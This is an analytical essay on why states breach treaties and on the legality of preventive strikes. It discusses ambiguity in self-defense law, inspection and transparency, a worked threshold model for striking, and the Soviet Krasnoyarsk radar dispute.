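The test rules show how ambiguity could cause a breach. If any of the tests violated the treaty, a likely reason is that the word "component" left room for argument and officials who were trying to obey the treaty resolved the doubt in their own favor. The broad interpretation looks more like a justification, because the administration already wanted the system. According to Chayes and Chayes, it preferred to "reinterpret" the treaty because abandoning it would have done more political damage at home. It had a lawful way out, since the treaty allowed a party to withdraw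 at short notice if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests.

A government planning a preventive strike has an even stronger reason to reinterpret the law. The prohibition on force binds states under customary international law as well as the UN Charter, so a state cannot escape it by giving notice of withdrawal. Without the Security Council's authorization, the government can claim the strike is legal only by interpreting self-defense broadly enough to cover it.

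### What counts as an armed attack

Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack to come first. According to Deeks, those who insist on an actual attack, including Henkin and the British lawyer Ian Brownlie, rely on the plain words "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers on this side worry that a hazy rule would replace a clear one, that governments would bypass the Security Council, and that rivals would try to pre-empt each other's pre-emptive attacks. Even Brownlie conceded that a state may sometimes use force against an apparently offensive operation before it becomes an attack.

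Their opponents rely on the word "inherent" in the same sentence of Article 51. They take this to mean that the article preserves the right of self-defence as it existed before the Charter. That right included the *Caroline* rule on imminent attacks, which the war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo later cited. Both readings have some support in the text, so this is a real ambiguity of the kind Chayes and Chayes described.

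The meaning of "armed attack" is also uncertain, as the American lawyers' disagreement over the missiles in Cuba showed. Since then, terrorist groups and cyber operations have created new borderline cases. Deeks observes that a cyber attack may arrive so fast that a state forbidden to act until it has no time left to deliberate would in effect have to suffer the attack. It is also uncertain whether cyber sabotage of a rival's AI program counts as an armed attack.

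Lawyers can even disagree about whether the attack has already happened. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), published three days after Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, considers the argument that the two countries were already at war. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein held that the requirement of necessity does not prevent a state fighting in self-defense from continuing until its enemy is no longer an effective military threat. On this view, a state already at war could destroy its enemy's nuclear program without showing that a nuclear attack was near.

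The analysis agrees that Israel and Iran had long been at war but rejects Dinstein's conclusion. It reports that most experts think the law on resorting to force continues to apply during a war. It adds that a significant change in the fighting, such as an attack on nuclear sites after a relative lull, needs a fresh justification. The disagreement matters for preventive strikes because rivals that fear each other enough to consider such a strike have often already exchanged fire.

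### How near a threat must be

Among those who accept some right to act before an attack, the strictest require the attack to be imminent in the ordinary sense of about to begin. The practical case for this rule is that a state that has to wait is more likely to try other means first and has more time to learn the enemy's real intentions. The objection is that virtually no historical use of force has satisfied the *Caroline* test, a finding Deeks cites from the political scientist Michael Doyle.

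The Lieber Institute analysis defends a looser test, which its writer proposed in 2003. A state may strike if an enemy has irrevocably committed itself to an attack and can carry it out, and if the strike falls within the last window of opportunity for an effective defense. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and needs the Security Council's authorization. The test is based on how long the defender can still act effectively rather than when the attack is expected, so a state might lawfully strike months before an attack if it would soon lose its chance to stop it.

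In an example Deeks gives, supporters of this approach would allow a state to bomb another state's weapons store if it has concrete intelligence that the other is about to hand nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not if it merely fears that such a transfer might happen one day. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood would treat an attack with weapons of mass destruction as imminent in circumstances where a conventional attack would not be, because nobody could protect the population once an attack with such weapons had begun. But Deeks warns that governments are usually very uncertain about a rival's ability and intention to use these weapons.

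The Lieber Institute analysis finds that Israel's attack on Iran failed the strict test of imminence, but that lawyers could reasonably argue either way under the looser window test. The argument for Israel depends on inferring intent from Iranian leaders' repeated threats, counting the likelihood of soon having a weapon as capability, and treating the risk that Iran would put a finished weapon underground as the closing of the window. According to the analysis, each condition needs "a somewhat liberal interpretation". Each step is defensible on its own, but together they bring the test close to permitting the preventive strikes it was meant to exclude.

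Unclear wording accounts for only part of these disputes. Deeks mentions imprecise terms, but also notes that some lawyers care most about limiting war and others about a state's security, and that governments have different intelligence and assess the evidence differently. There are also few cases to learn from, and lawyers disagree about how much weight to give state practice. A better definition of "imminent" would settle some of these arguments, but it would not help a government determine whether its intelligence was correct. A government that attacks because it wrongly believes a rival is about to launch missiles has made a mistake of fact that clearer law would not have prevented.

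The law is also clearer for some strikes than for others. Reasonable lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first to stop an attack it expects soon. But a government that strikes alone to stop a rival from gaining a capability that may be years away will find it hard to attribute the breach to ambiguity in the UN Charter.

### Telling a cause from a justification

Ambiguity could still contribute to a decision to strike by weakening the opposition inside a government. When the law is in dispute, supporters of an attack can argue for a reading of self-defense that permits it, which is easier than persuading colleagues to accept an outright violation. If ministers are evenly divided, that may decide the matter. Ambiguity is a cause of the strike in this sense if a clearer rule would have led to a different decision.

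Nobody can observe what a government would have ordered under a clearer rule, but the dates of its legal opinions are one useful source of evidence. An opinion written before the crisis is better evidence of sincere belief than one commissioned after ministers have approved the targets. Dates are not conclusive, because a government may adopt a permissive reading years in advance to keep its options open. The American National Security Strategy of 2002, for example, could be read as a sincere view of the law or as preparation for later wars.

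Evidence that the legal reading changed the plan is more telling. The law has probably had an effect when lawyers say that only a limited operation would be lawful and the government limits the operation to its own disadvantage. If lawyers object to one theory of self-defense and officials replace it with another without changing the plan, the officials were probably only using the law's uncertainty as a convenient justification.

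Another test is reciprocity: whether the government would accept the same interpretation from a rival. The secret missile defense rules fail this test if Chayes and Chayes were right about how the United States would have treated similar Soviet tests. Preventive strikes have particular difficulty passing it. A state that claims a right to attack because it will soon lose the chance has to consider that its target can see the attack being prepared and may be able to make the same claim.

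Most of this evidence stays secret for a long time. Historians could examine the American decision of 1962 closely only because of Kennedy's recordings. Governments that have to respond to an attack within days can examine only its published justification and the attacker's past statements about similar attacks by others. They can judge how good the legal defense is, but they will seldom know whether ambiguity was a cause of the attack.

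### Limited capacity

Chayes and Chayes's example of limited capacity is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required each party to report every year on its consumption of CFCs, the main such chemicals. Four years after the signing, only about half the parties had complied fully. An expert group set up by the parties found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries without the technical expertise to collect the data.

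A government that does not know how much of a chemical its factories use cannot report the amount, even if it wants to. A statistician might help it find the figure, but punishment would not. The Montreal Protocol could not work without accurate reports, so its parties and secretariat made strenuous efforts to get them, with some success. It was also the first treaty whose parties committed to giving developing countries significant help with the extra costs of compliance.

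Limited capacity can hinder compliance by rich states too. The industrial countries that agreed to control exports of sensitive nuclear technology relied on national regulations, but inspectors later found that Iraq's weapons program had obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany. Chayes and Chayes noted that those two governments were presumably as willing and able to control such exports as any other.

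They also limited this explanation to treaties that require a state to do something. Only states conduct nuclear weapons tests, and every state, "no matter how primitive its structure or limited its resources", can refrain from testing in the atmosphere. After the Soviet Union broke up, by contrast, some of its successors may have lacked the technical knowledge or the money to destroy the nuclear weapons covered by START.

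Like the test ban, the prohibition on force requires no expertise, money or new legislation to obey. A state can comply by keeping its aircraft on the ground. In a few marginal cases, a government may lack the capacity to comply because it cannot control officers who attack without orders or stop armed groups from raiding a neighbor. These cases have little in common with a strike that a head of government has considered and ordered.

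Military weakness may still give a government a motive to strike. A state without reliable missile defenses, or without bombs that can reach a deeply buried site, may conclude it must attack early or not at all. But it is able to refrain from attacking, so its weakness does not excuse a breach the way a shortage of statisticians excuses a missing report. Help may nevertheless be useful, because if allies supplied better defenses, the government would have less reason to think its last opportunity to attack was near.

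### Delay

Some treaties require changes that no government could make at once, so drafters often include transitional periods, as they did in the 1945 agreement that created the International Monetary Fund and in the Montreal Protocol. START gave the parties seven years to make their reductions, in phases of three, two and two years. Halfway through, a party could have far more weapons than the final limit and still be on schedule. Chayes and Chayes therefore warned that a picture of compliance at any one moment may be misleading.

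Obligations can also grow over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research and information. Two years later the Montreal Protocol called for halving CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end it by that date. European governments took a similar approach to air pollution, signing a general agreement in 1979 and then setting separate limits on sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Chayes and Chayes regarded human rights treaties as an extreme case, in which the parties began a process of bringing their conduct into line with the rules that might take a very long time.

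States need no transition period to comply with the prohibition on force because they have nothing to build or phase out. A government that isn't attacking anyone already complies fully and can continue to do so indefinitely without doing anything new. A gradual target, such as halving unlawful attacks within ten years, wouldn't be sensible.

One could object that the ban on force, like a human rights treaty, sets an ideal that states can approach only gradually. The Charter's drafters also expected the Security Council to protect states from threats, and it has often failed to do so. Deeks reports that a few scholars accept preventive strikes because they consider the Charter defunct. But arguing that circumstances have defeated the original bargain is different from asking for more time to comply. Chayes and Chayes treated significantly changed circumstances as a reason a state might break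 a treaty deliberately.

### The causes tested on European air pollution

The managerial model may be right about the treaties it was designed for even if limited capacity and delay cannot explain a decision to attack. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol is a good test. It set national ceilings for 2010 on emissions of sulfur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds (chemicals that help form smog), and several parties exceeded theirs. *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* (Kokkvoll Tveit 2018) examines one of them, Norway. Kokkvoll Tveit also published a test of ambiguity, limited capacity and delay as causes across the protocol's parties that year.

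To test for ambiguity, he read the protocol closely and looked for disagreements over its meaning. He found clear language and no disagreements, which is not surprising because the obligation consists of a number of tonnes and a date. Germany, for instance, could emit no more than 1,081 thousand tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year from 2010.

To test whether capacity affected compliance, he used regressions to compare each state's compliance with its income per person and its World Bank scores for government quality, which draw on surveys of experts, citizens and businesses. Greater capacity did not improve compliance. In one of the checks, which allowed for differences between the four kinds of pollutant, more capable states complied less.

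He tested the third cause by asking whether the parties had enough time and whether unexpected social or economic developments had upset their plans. He judged that their roughly eleven years were adequate, and unexpected developments explained only a small part of the failures. "On Compliance" put more emphasis on how long planned changes take, but the finding on adequate time applies to both versions of the cause.

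Norway is an example of a capable state that missed a clear target. A 1999 study estimated that Norway could meet its ceiling for nitrogen oxides at an annual cost of 200 to 300 million kroner, and experts repeatedly warned the government that it would miss the target. Ministers continued to favor oil and gas production and did not introduce a tax on these emissions until 2007, too late to meet the deadline. Kokkvoll Tveit found little support for the managerial explanations, but concluded that Norway's policies did not fit the enforcement model either, because a government that cared only about its own net benefit would have had little reason to impose such a costly tax so late.

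He later examined 176 national targets under five European air pollution protocols and again found that states with more capacity tended to comply less. He suggested that a competent government is also better at pursuing goals that conflict with the treaty, so capacity helps compliance only if the government gives compliance priority. He had no statistical measure of governments' intentions, so this explanation remains a conjecture for pollution. Part of it is clearly true for preventive strikes, because a state needs good intelligence and a capable air force to destroy a distant reactor, and weaker states comply with the ban partly because they have no choice.

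A study of European Union law also casts doubt on the claim that breaches are seldom deliberate. Political Science Now's *The Politics of International Oversight* (2018) describes a formal model tested on more than 13,000 cases that the European Commission brought against member states between 2003 and 2013. The results suggest that governments break EU law more often on purpose than by accident. EU law has much stronger supervision than most treaties, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

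These findings do not discredit the managerial model in general. Most of the states in the pollution studies are fairly capable by world standards, whereas the countries that failed to report on CFCs were mostly poor. A protocol with exact numerical ceilings also provides very little evidence about vague treaties. Compliance is also weak evidence that a treaty worked. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, expected the parties to meet most of the Gothenburg ceilings, often because of other developments such as joining the EU or changes in EU farm policy. The Loop's *Not just carrots and sticks*, a comparison of major environmental cases, found that several approaches could get states to implement their obligations, but only under specific conditions.

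The result on ambiguity therefore provides little evidence about the much less settled law of self-defense. The result on capacity is more relevant to the use of force because it shows that a state can have everything it needs to comply and still prioritize something else.

### The state under suspicion

Capacity and delay may explain more about the state that is attacked. A state suspected of building a weapon usually has obligations that require action, which may include declaring its nuclear material, keeping accurate accounts, preparing sites for inspectors, controlling exports or destroying old stocks by a deadline. These tasks take trained people and time, and a state can fail at any of them without intending to cheat.

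A rival that already expects cheating may mistake a late declaration for concealment and a discrepancy in the accounts for missing bomb material. Even a state that is on schedule may seem to be stalling if the rival looks only at what remains to be done. Inspectors can add to the suspicion by accurately reporting that they cannot rule out diversion, because some governments may take this to mean that they have found it. The rival may then attack in response to a breach that the other state did not choose, or when no breach has occurred.

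Some states cheat deliberately and have every reason to plead incompetence. Their response to an offer of technical help can provide some evidence of whether they are cheating or lack capacity. A government that merely lacks expertise should welcome accountants and engineers, whereas one with a secret program has reason to keep them away or restrict them to harmless sites. But an honest government may also refuse foreign experts who could pass information to its enemies. Gathering this evidence also takes time. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, half its parties had still not fully reported their use of a refrigerant. A government that believes its last chance to strike is a few weeks away is unlikely to wait that long for another state to put its records in order.

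## Transparency and reporting when a strike is being considered

Openness is the managerial model's main remedy for suspicion between states. If governments publish what they are doing and let others check it, an honest state can correct its mistakes before a rival takes them for cheating. Under most environmental and labor treaties, a state with a poor report can expect embarrassment, pressure or perhaps an offer of help. A state suspected of building a nuclear weapon has more to fear, because a rival may use the information it discloses to decide whether and where to attack.

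### How openness encourages compliance

*Transparency, Norms, and Strategic Interaction*, a chapter of *The New Sovereignty* (Chayes and Chayes, 1998 edition), describes three functions of information about what treaty parties are doing. It helps states coordinate when they want to act alike. It reassures states that are willing to comply only if others do. It deters states tempted to cheat, because they expect the other parties to find out.

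States need the least information about one another when a treaty only coordinates their behavior. Countries that share air traffic procedures, for example, gain nothing by secretly departing from them. Under an arms limit, however, each side might gain by hiding weapons while the other disarms. Drawing on work by the political scientist Duncan Snidal, Dai (2002) explains in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that states that only have to coordinate need to know one another's preferences, but states that could gain by cheating also need to know what the others have done. A government that suspects a rival of building a bomb therefore learns little from the rival's statements of intent.

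Antonia Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, wrote that distrust is inherent in arms control, so verification has to deter potential violators and reassure states that comply. Verification did both to a limited extent during the Cold War, though she thought the nuclear arsenals themselves deterred each side far more. She also returned to the strategist Fred Iklé's famous question, "After Detection ... What?" Detection deters cheating only if it has unpleasant consequences. Under most treaties these are verbal pressure or the loss of some benefit, but for a secret nuclear program the consequence may be an air strike. Openness then deters cheating partly through the threat of force, which the managerial model was supposed to make less necessary.

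In 1977 the US Congress required "adequate verification" of arms control agreements. According to Chayes and Chayes, Carter administration officials took this to mean that the United States should be able to identify significant attempts at evasion in time to respond effectively. This standard allows small breaches to go undetected. It suited the Cold War, when a few hidden missiles could hardly have changed the balance between two enormous arsenals. It is less reassuring when the suspected state has no nuclear weapons, because one or two hidden bombs would be a very large change. A government may also take "in time to respond" to mean early enough to bomb the facility where the weapons are being made.

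### Who detects a breach

According to Dai, who detects a treaty breach and who makes it public depend on whether governments want to protect the victims, and on whether the victims can easily see both the effects of the breach and who caused it. Combining these two conditions gives four kinds of monitoring.

| | Victims can easily detect a breach | Victims cannot easily detect it |
|---|---|---|
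| Governments want to protect the victims | Victims find the breach and their governments complain (world trade rules) | A treaty organization investigates (International Monetary Fund loans, nuclear non-proliferation) |
| Governments have little or only a mixed interest in protecting them | Victims and private groups report it (human rights) | Private groups do most of the investigating (environmental treaties) |

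An air strike is easy to detect by these criteria. The victim is a state that feels the effects at once and usually knows whose aircraft dropped the bombs, though it may find cyber sabotage harder to trace. A secret weapons program is much harder to detect, because its potential victims feel no effects unless the state tests a weapon, and secrecy keeps most insiders quiet. South Africa, for example, kept twenty years of nuclear activity largely out of public view. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, governments therefore pay the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect on behalf of them all.

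A government that fears a rival's weapons may have years of inspection reports on that rival, but the rival has no comparable source of information about plans to attack it. A state that uses force in self-defense must report this to the Security Council, but only after it has acted. Existing treaties and organizations are therefore much better at exposing breaches of arms treaties than at warning of breaches of the ban on force.

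Dai adds that central inspection is expensive and depends on a few states that value the information enough to pay for it, even if they must pay alone. Some of those states may also have the aircraft to carry out a strike based on what the inspectors find.

### From declaration to inspection to assessment

Monitoring usually begins with a state's own account of its conduct, and many states fail to provide one. In 1992 the UN Secretary-General surveyed the 164 parties to the main human rights conventions and found that nearly all were behind on at least one report. The US General Accounting Office looked at seven environmental treaties and found that only 13 of 57 parties had filed any report in 1990. The International Labor Organization, by contrast, has received more than 80 percent of the reports due in every year except during the Second World War. Dai, who collected these figures, attributes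 this high rate partly to the workers and employers who sit on the organization's conference committee and can contradict a government's account.

Chayes and Chayes thought that states usually fail to report because reporting is a low priority or their administration is weak, and that other parties tend to treat missing reports as technical failures. A late report is therefore weak evidence of a secret weapon. A state with one hidden plant can also report fully and on time on all its other plants, so punctual reporting is weak evidence of innocence.

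How well inspectors can check a state's declaration depends on what they are looking for. Missile silos were large and fixed, so the superpowers could count them by satellite, and they opened the silo roofs at agreed times to show that the missiles were still inside. Small laboratories and chemical plants require closer methods, such as environmental sampling, and Antonia Chayes warned that even 20 kilometers may be too far away. International organizations can't afford their own satellites, so they buy time on other people's. A cheating state that learns the schedule can stop work while the satellite passes. When Chayes wrote, the IAEA's safeguards were still far from able to find everything that a state had not declared.

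Closer inspection needs the state's consent, and even states with no treaty breach to hide sometimes refuse to give it. The United States had long demanded on-site inspection, but drew back when the Soviet Union accepted it almost without limit in 1987. When the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it claimed a right to refuse, on national security grounds, the challenge inspections that another party can demand at short notice. It also barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Concern for trade secrets explains part of this resistance. Antonia Chayes feared that other states would follow the American example.

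Someone then has to decide what the evidence means. Equipment with both civilian and military uses can lead to a false accusation or conceal a real danger. Antonia Chayes's example was the pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed under President Clinton. States can disagree even about a large object in plain view. The Soviet Union, for example, long maintained that its radar at Krasnoyarsk tracked objects in space and was therefore legal.

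A state may also detect a violation and not respond. Before building the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union had put other radars as far as 400 kilometers inside its border, although the ABM Treaty required such radars to be on the edge of its territory. The United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes reported that some observers thought this silence contributed to the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border.

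Each party to a two-state treaty judges the evidence for itself, but when a treaty has many parties, an international organization usually does the checking, and governments may doubt its competence or objectivity. An accurate assessment can restrain a government only if its leaders trust the assessment more than their own suspicions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors were closer to the truth than American intelligence, but this did not prevent the war.

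### A threshold for a strike

A simple rule shows how the same inspection can make one government less likely to strike and another more likely. It is an invented illustration, not a published model, and its numbers describe no real country. A government strikes if

q × s × D > c

where q is the chance, as the government sees it, that its rival is cheating, s is the chance that a strike would work, D is the harm the government would avoid by destroying a real weapons program, and c is the cost of attacking. Suppose that D is 100, s is 0.6 and c is 20. The government then strikes if q is above 20 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or about 0.33.

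Suppose also that inspectors catch 80 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse 10 percent of innocent states. A government that starts with q at 0.4 will attack if there is no inspection. Out of 100 rivals that look this suspicious, 40 are cheating and 60 are innocent. The inspectors accuse 32 of the cheats and 6 of the innocent states, and give the other 62 a clean report. Of those 62, 8 are cheating, so a clean report lowers q to 0.13 and the government calls off the attack. An accusation raises q to 0.84 and the government attacks. The inspection therefore cuts the chance of a strike from 1 to 0.38.

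A government that starts with q at 0.3 will not attack without an inspection. Out of 100 rivals with this q, 30 are cheating, and the inspectors accuse 24 of them along with 7 of the 70 innocent states. An accusation raises q to 0.77, well above the threshold for attacking, so the inspection raises the chance of a strike from 0 to 0.31. Seven of every 31 strikes would hit an innocent state.

| Starting q | Chance of a strike without inspection | q after a clean report | q after an accusation | Chance of a strike with inspection |
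|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The inspectors' report helps each government make better decisions by its own standards, but it can also lead the potential attacker to attack more often.

With these numbers, an inspection can change the decision only if q starts between about 0.06 and 0.69. Below that range, even an accusation would not justify an attack, and above it, even a clean report would not prevent one. Within the range, a government that was ready to attack will hold back after a clean report, and one that was holding back will have reason to attack after an accusation. The case for sending inspectors is therefore strongest when an attack already looks likely, if the attacker can still be persuaded.

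Inspectors may also learn where the important equipment is and how well the state has protected it. If these details raise s to 0.8, the threshold for q falls to 0.25. A government that starts with q at 0.3 would then attack even without new evidence about whether its rival was cheating. A clean report may also fail to prevent a strike. If the government starts with q at 0.65, a clean report lowers it to 0.29, which is below the threshold when s is 0.6 but above it when s is 0.8.

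### What the rule leaves out

The most important omission is deterrence. The example compares the same rivals with and without inspectors, but a state that expects inspection may never start a weapons program. If the prospect of inspection reduced q from 0.3 to 0.05, an accusation would raise it only to 0.30, and no strike would follow. If it reduced q only to 0.15, the chance of a strike would still be about 0.2, compared with zero when q is 0.3 and there are no inspectors. The net effect depends on how many states inspection deters, which cannot be calculated from the rule.

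The rule also treats c, the cost of attacking, as fixed. A public clean report would probably raise c, because allies would be less willing to support an attack and critics could point to the inspectors' findings. A public accusation would probably lower it. Any weight a government gives to the prohibition on force should also be included in c. At a starting q of 0.4, the expected benefit of a strike is 24, so a legal concern that raised c from 20 to 25 would prevent it. After an accusation, the expected benefit is about 51, and the same concern would not change the decision.

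The rule also leaves out timing and diplomacy. Waiting for another inspection may reveal more, but it may also give the rival time to move equipment underground, which would lower s. A diplomatic agreement to close a suspect plant, for example, might remove the danger with less harm than bombing.

### Secret weapons programs and preventive war

The illustration takes the government's suspicion as given. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) include the rival's decision to arm in their analysis. Other scholars had argued that a large and rapid shift in power, caused by economic growth, is enough to cause a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro reply that most such shifts come from military investment, a choice that a state might make differently if it expected a rival to respond.

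In a formal model, peace prevails if each state can see the other's military investment perfectly. A state that began a program large enough to change the balance of power would face a preventive war before it could finish, so it does not begin. If the investment can be hidden, a state may hope to complete its weapon before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a program exists.

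Debs and Monteiro's argument supports Chayes and Chayes on the value of transparency, because it traces some preventive wars to missing information. But the peace in their model depends on a credible threat of preventive war, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter would normally forbid. In the managerial model, transparency reassures states and helps them solve problems together, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model it prevents war by letting a state see early enough what it would have to attack.

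The result for perfect transparency also doesn't show that every improvement in transparency makes war less likely. Real inspectors miss some cheats and accuse some innocent states. The example with q at 0.3 showed that a somewhat better-informed government may attack more often, though it left out deterrence, which is central to Debs and Monteiro's argument. A government designing an inspection system needs to consider both how many weapons programs the system would discourage and how many attacks its findings would provoke.

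### Why an innocent state may refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why an innocent state may not provide transparency even when doing so could prevent a war. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, although rivals could in principle agree to the same balance of power and save most of the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting the rival look wherever it wanted.

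They argue that a workable agreement must reveal enough to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a large military advantage. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no prohibited weapons may also learn how to attack it. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much, no level of access will be acceptable to both sides.

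In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another watches it. In each round, the watching state either takes costly action, such as a strike, or offers a settlement. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest secretly in arms. Without an agreement, the other state keeps monitors out and arms when it can, and the watching state may respond with war or its own arms buildup.

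Some agreements need no inspectors because the watching state's own intelligence is good enough. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the state can expect W from a conflict, compared with the V it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is what the state risks losing. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict and arming, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded. The factor δ discounts future gains. If the watching state can never detect an unfinished program, the term in square brackets equals λ, which is small. If it always can, the term equals 1 and the state risks the whole reward.

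Admitting inspectors makes cheating less attractive by raising the chance of detection. But it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war against the state it inspects. If the improvement is large enough, the watching state does better by breaking the deal and attacking. The rise in s from 0.6 to 0.8 in the illustration creates the same danger, but here the inspected state foresees it and keeps the inspectors out.

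Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three historical cases. They contend that Iraq obstructed inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that general arms limits would have required because it did not want to reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on them to make sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the construction of large warships, which governments could check through espionage. Coe and Vaynman found the problem in virtually every superpower negotiation of the Cold War. Most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, and the two sides accepted inspectors only where the security risk looked fairly small.

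Antonia Chayes explained the late Cold War inspections differently. She thought they became possible because political relations improved, beginning with Mikhail Gorbachev's change of position in 1986. The two explanations are compatible, since a friendlier government is less likely to use inspection data for an attack, but they lead to different advice. If the main obstacle is the military value of the data, negotiators can try to limit what inspectors see. If it is hostility, better inspection rules will achieve little until relations improve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that the two sides must at least be open to making an agreement before asking how to enforce it. A War on the Rocks analysis offers more hope, finding that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

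Coe and Vaynman's model is a limited guide to preventive strikes. In it, inspectors can miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Without false accusations, the chance of a strike in the illustration with q at 0.3 would be 0.24 instead of 0.31, and every strike would hit a state that had cheated. The model also treats invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and an arms buildup as equivalent responses. That is reasonable for explaining why arms control is rare, but much of the historical evidence concerns arms races, and a government that would readily build more missiles in response to a rival's program may be unwilling to bomb it.

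Their argument does change what a rival should conclude from a refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of cheating states refuse inspectors. If half of innocent states also refuse, a refusal raises q from 0.3 to 0.44, enough to justify a strike under the original rule. If 80 percent of innocent states refuse because they fear spying, q rises only to about 0.325, just below the threshold. A government that treats every refusal as proof of cheating will sometimes attack an innocent state that only wanted to hide its weaknesses.

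New technology may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and artificial intelligence can collect more information or make it easier to analyze, but that any improvement that also helps espionage makes openness more dangerous for the observed state. War on the Rocks has applied Coe and Vaynman's argument to the verification of AI agreements.

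An international inspectorate could partly remedy this by telling governments whether a state is complying without giving them floor plans, locations or the names of scientists. That would limit the rise in s and might persuade more innocent states to admit inspectors. But a government that receives only the finding has to trust the inspectors. If it doubts their competence or independence, it will ask for the underlying data, including the details that would help it plan an attack.

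## Consultation, dispute settlement and the duty to give reasons

Inspectors can find that a state has built something a treaty prohibits, but other governments still have to get the state to give it up. Governments constantly criticize and defend one another's conduct, often in legal terms, and in the managerial model this is the main tool for restoring compliance. Chayes and Chayes called it jawboning, and in their model it is also the response to deliberate breaches.

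### How jawboning works

Jawboning begins when another party to the treaty, or its secretariat, points to conduct that seems to break a rule and asks the government responsible to explain. Governments usually dispute the facts, argue that the rule does not cover what they did, say that they lack the means to comply, or ask for more time. They rarely say that they broke the rule because they wanted to.

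Each answer calls for a different response. If the facts are in dispute, the parties can exchange data or arrange a visit. If they disagree about what the rule means, they can negotiate or go to a tribunal. They can respond to other pleas with help or a timetable. These responses enable a government to comply if it was telling the truth and remove its excuse if it was lying. If the other parties persist, the government will have no excuses left and will have to choose between complying and openly flouting the rule.

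The other parties to a treaty do not need to know at the start whether a breach was intentional. They treat every breach as a possible mistake and conclude that it was deliberate only after every excuse has failed. This protects honest governments from false accusations, but it is slow, and a cheating government can use each round of questions to gain time.

Jawboning works only if governments dislike being seen to flout a rule. In *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes argued that they have reason to, because almost every state now depends on a web of agreements about trade, money, security and the environment, and can achieve little outside them. For such a state, sovereignty consists mainly in being a member in good standing of the international system, rather than in freedom from outside interference, as in the traditional view. Openly defying one agreement puts that standing at risk,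 so a government has reason to answer its critics even if nobody threatens sanctions.

This argument resembles the enforcement model because loss of standing is a penalty, but no single state has to organize it or bear the burden of imposing it. The penalty is probably smallest for great powers, which other states need too much to exclude, and for isolated states, which have little standing to lose. Both matter here because a great power may order a preventive strike and an isolated state is a likely target.

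### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is the Chayeses' best example of a deliberate breach that ended in compliance. Article 6 of the ABM Treaty required each side to place early-warning radars "along the periphery" of its territory, facing outward. A radar on the border can warn of approaching missiles, but it cannot follow them across the country or guide interceptors toward them. A large radar in the interior might do those two things, and so help run the nationwide missile defense that the treaty prohibited.

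In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building such a radar about 700 kilometers from the Mongolian border, pointing northeast across Siberia. In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Podvig and Woolf (2019) attribute the choice of site to convenience, which apparently mattered more to Soviet planners than the treaty did. They question the radar's military importance because it was unsuitable for directing a missile defense. But its location plainly violated the treaty. Chayes and Chayes thought this was the only one of the many Soviet violations alleged by the United States in these years that was not open to argument.

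The two governments could already take such complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body they had created along with the 1972 agreements. It discussed compliance, changes in the strategic situation and ways to strengthen the treaty, but had no power to judge or punish. Each government analyzed its own intelligence and decided for itself whether the other had complied, then used the commission to ask for an explanation or negotiate a correction.

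The United States raised concerns about the radar in the commission in 1983 and included the radar in a State Department compliance report the following year. US motives were mixed. President Reagan had recently announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, and Podvig and Woolf note that the accusation helped his administration answer critics of the program.

The Soviet Union replied that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" broad enough to include Krasnoyarsk. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. This complaint had some technical merit, but the Soviet Union never secured a deal in which both sides dropped their accusations. Stefanovich (2020), a Russian arms control specialist responding to Podvig and Woolf, argued that accounts of the dispute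 should give these Soviet concerns more weight, and considered it significant that the American radars never became as prominent an issue as the Soviet one. Jawboning evidently does not always put equal pressure on both sides, even when both have something to explain.

In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar would be no use for directing a missile defense, but they found that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty. They also doubted that it would be much good at tracking objects in space, a point that Soviet representatives had to concede in the commission.

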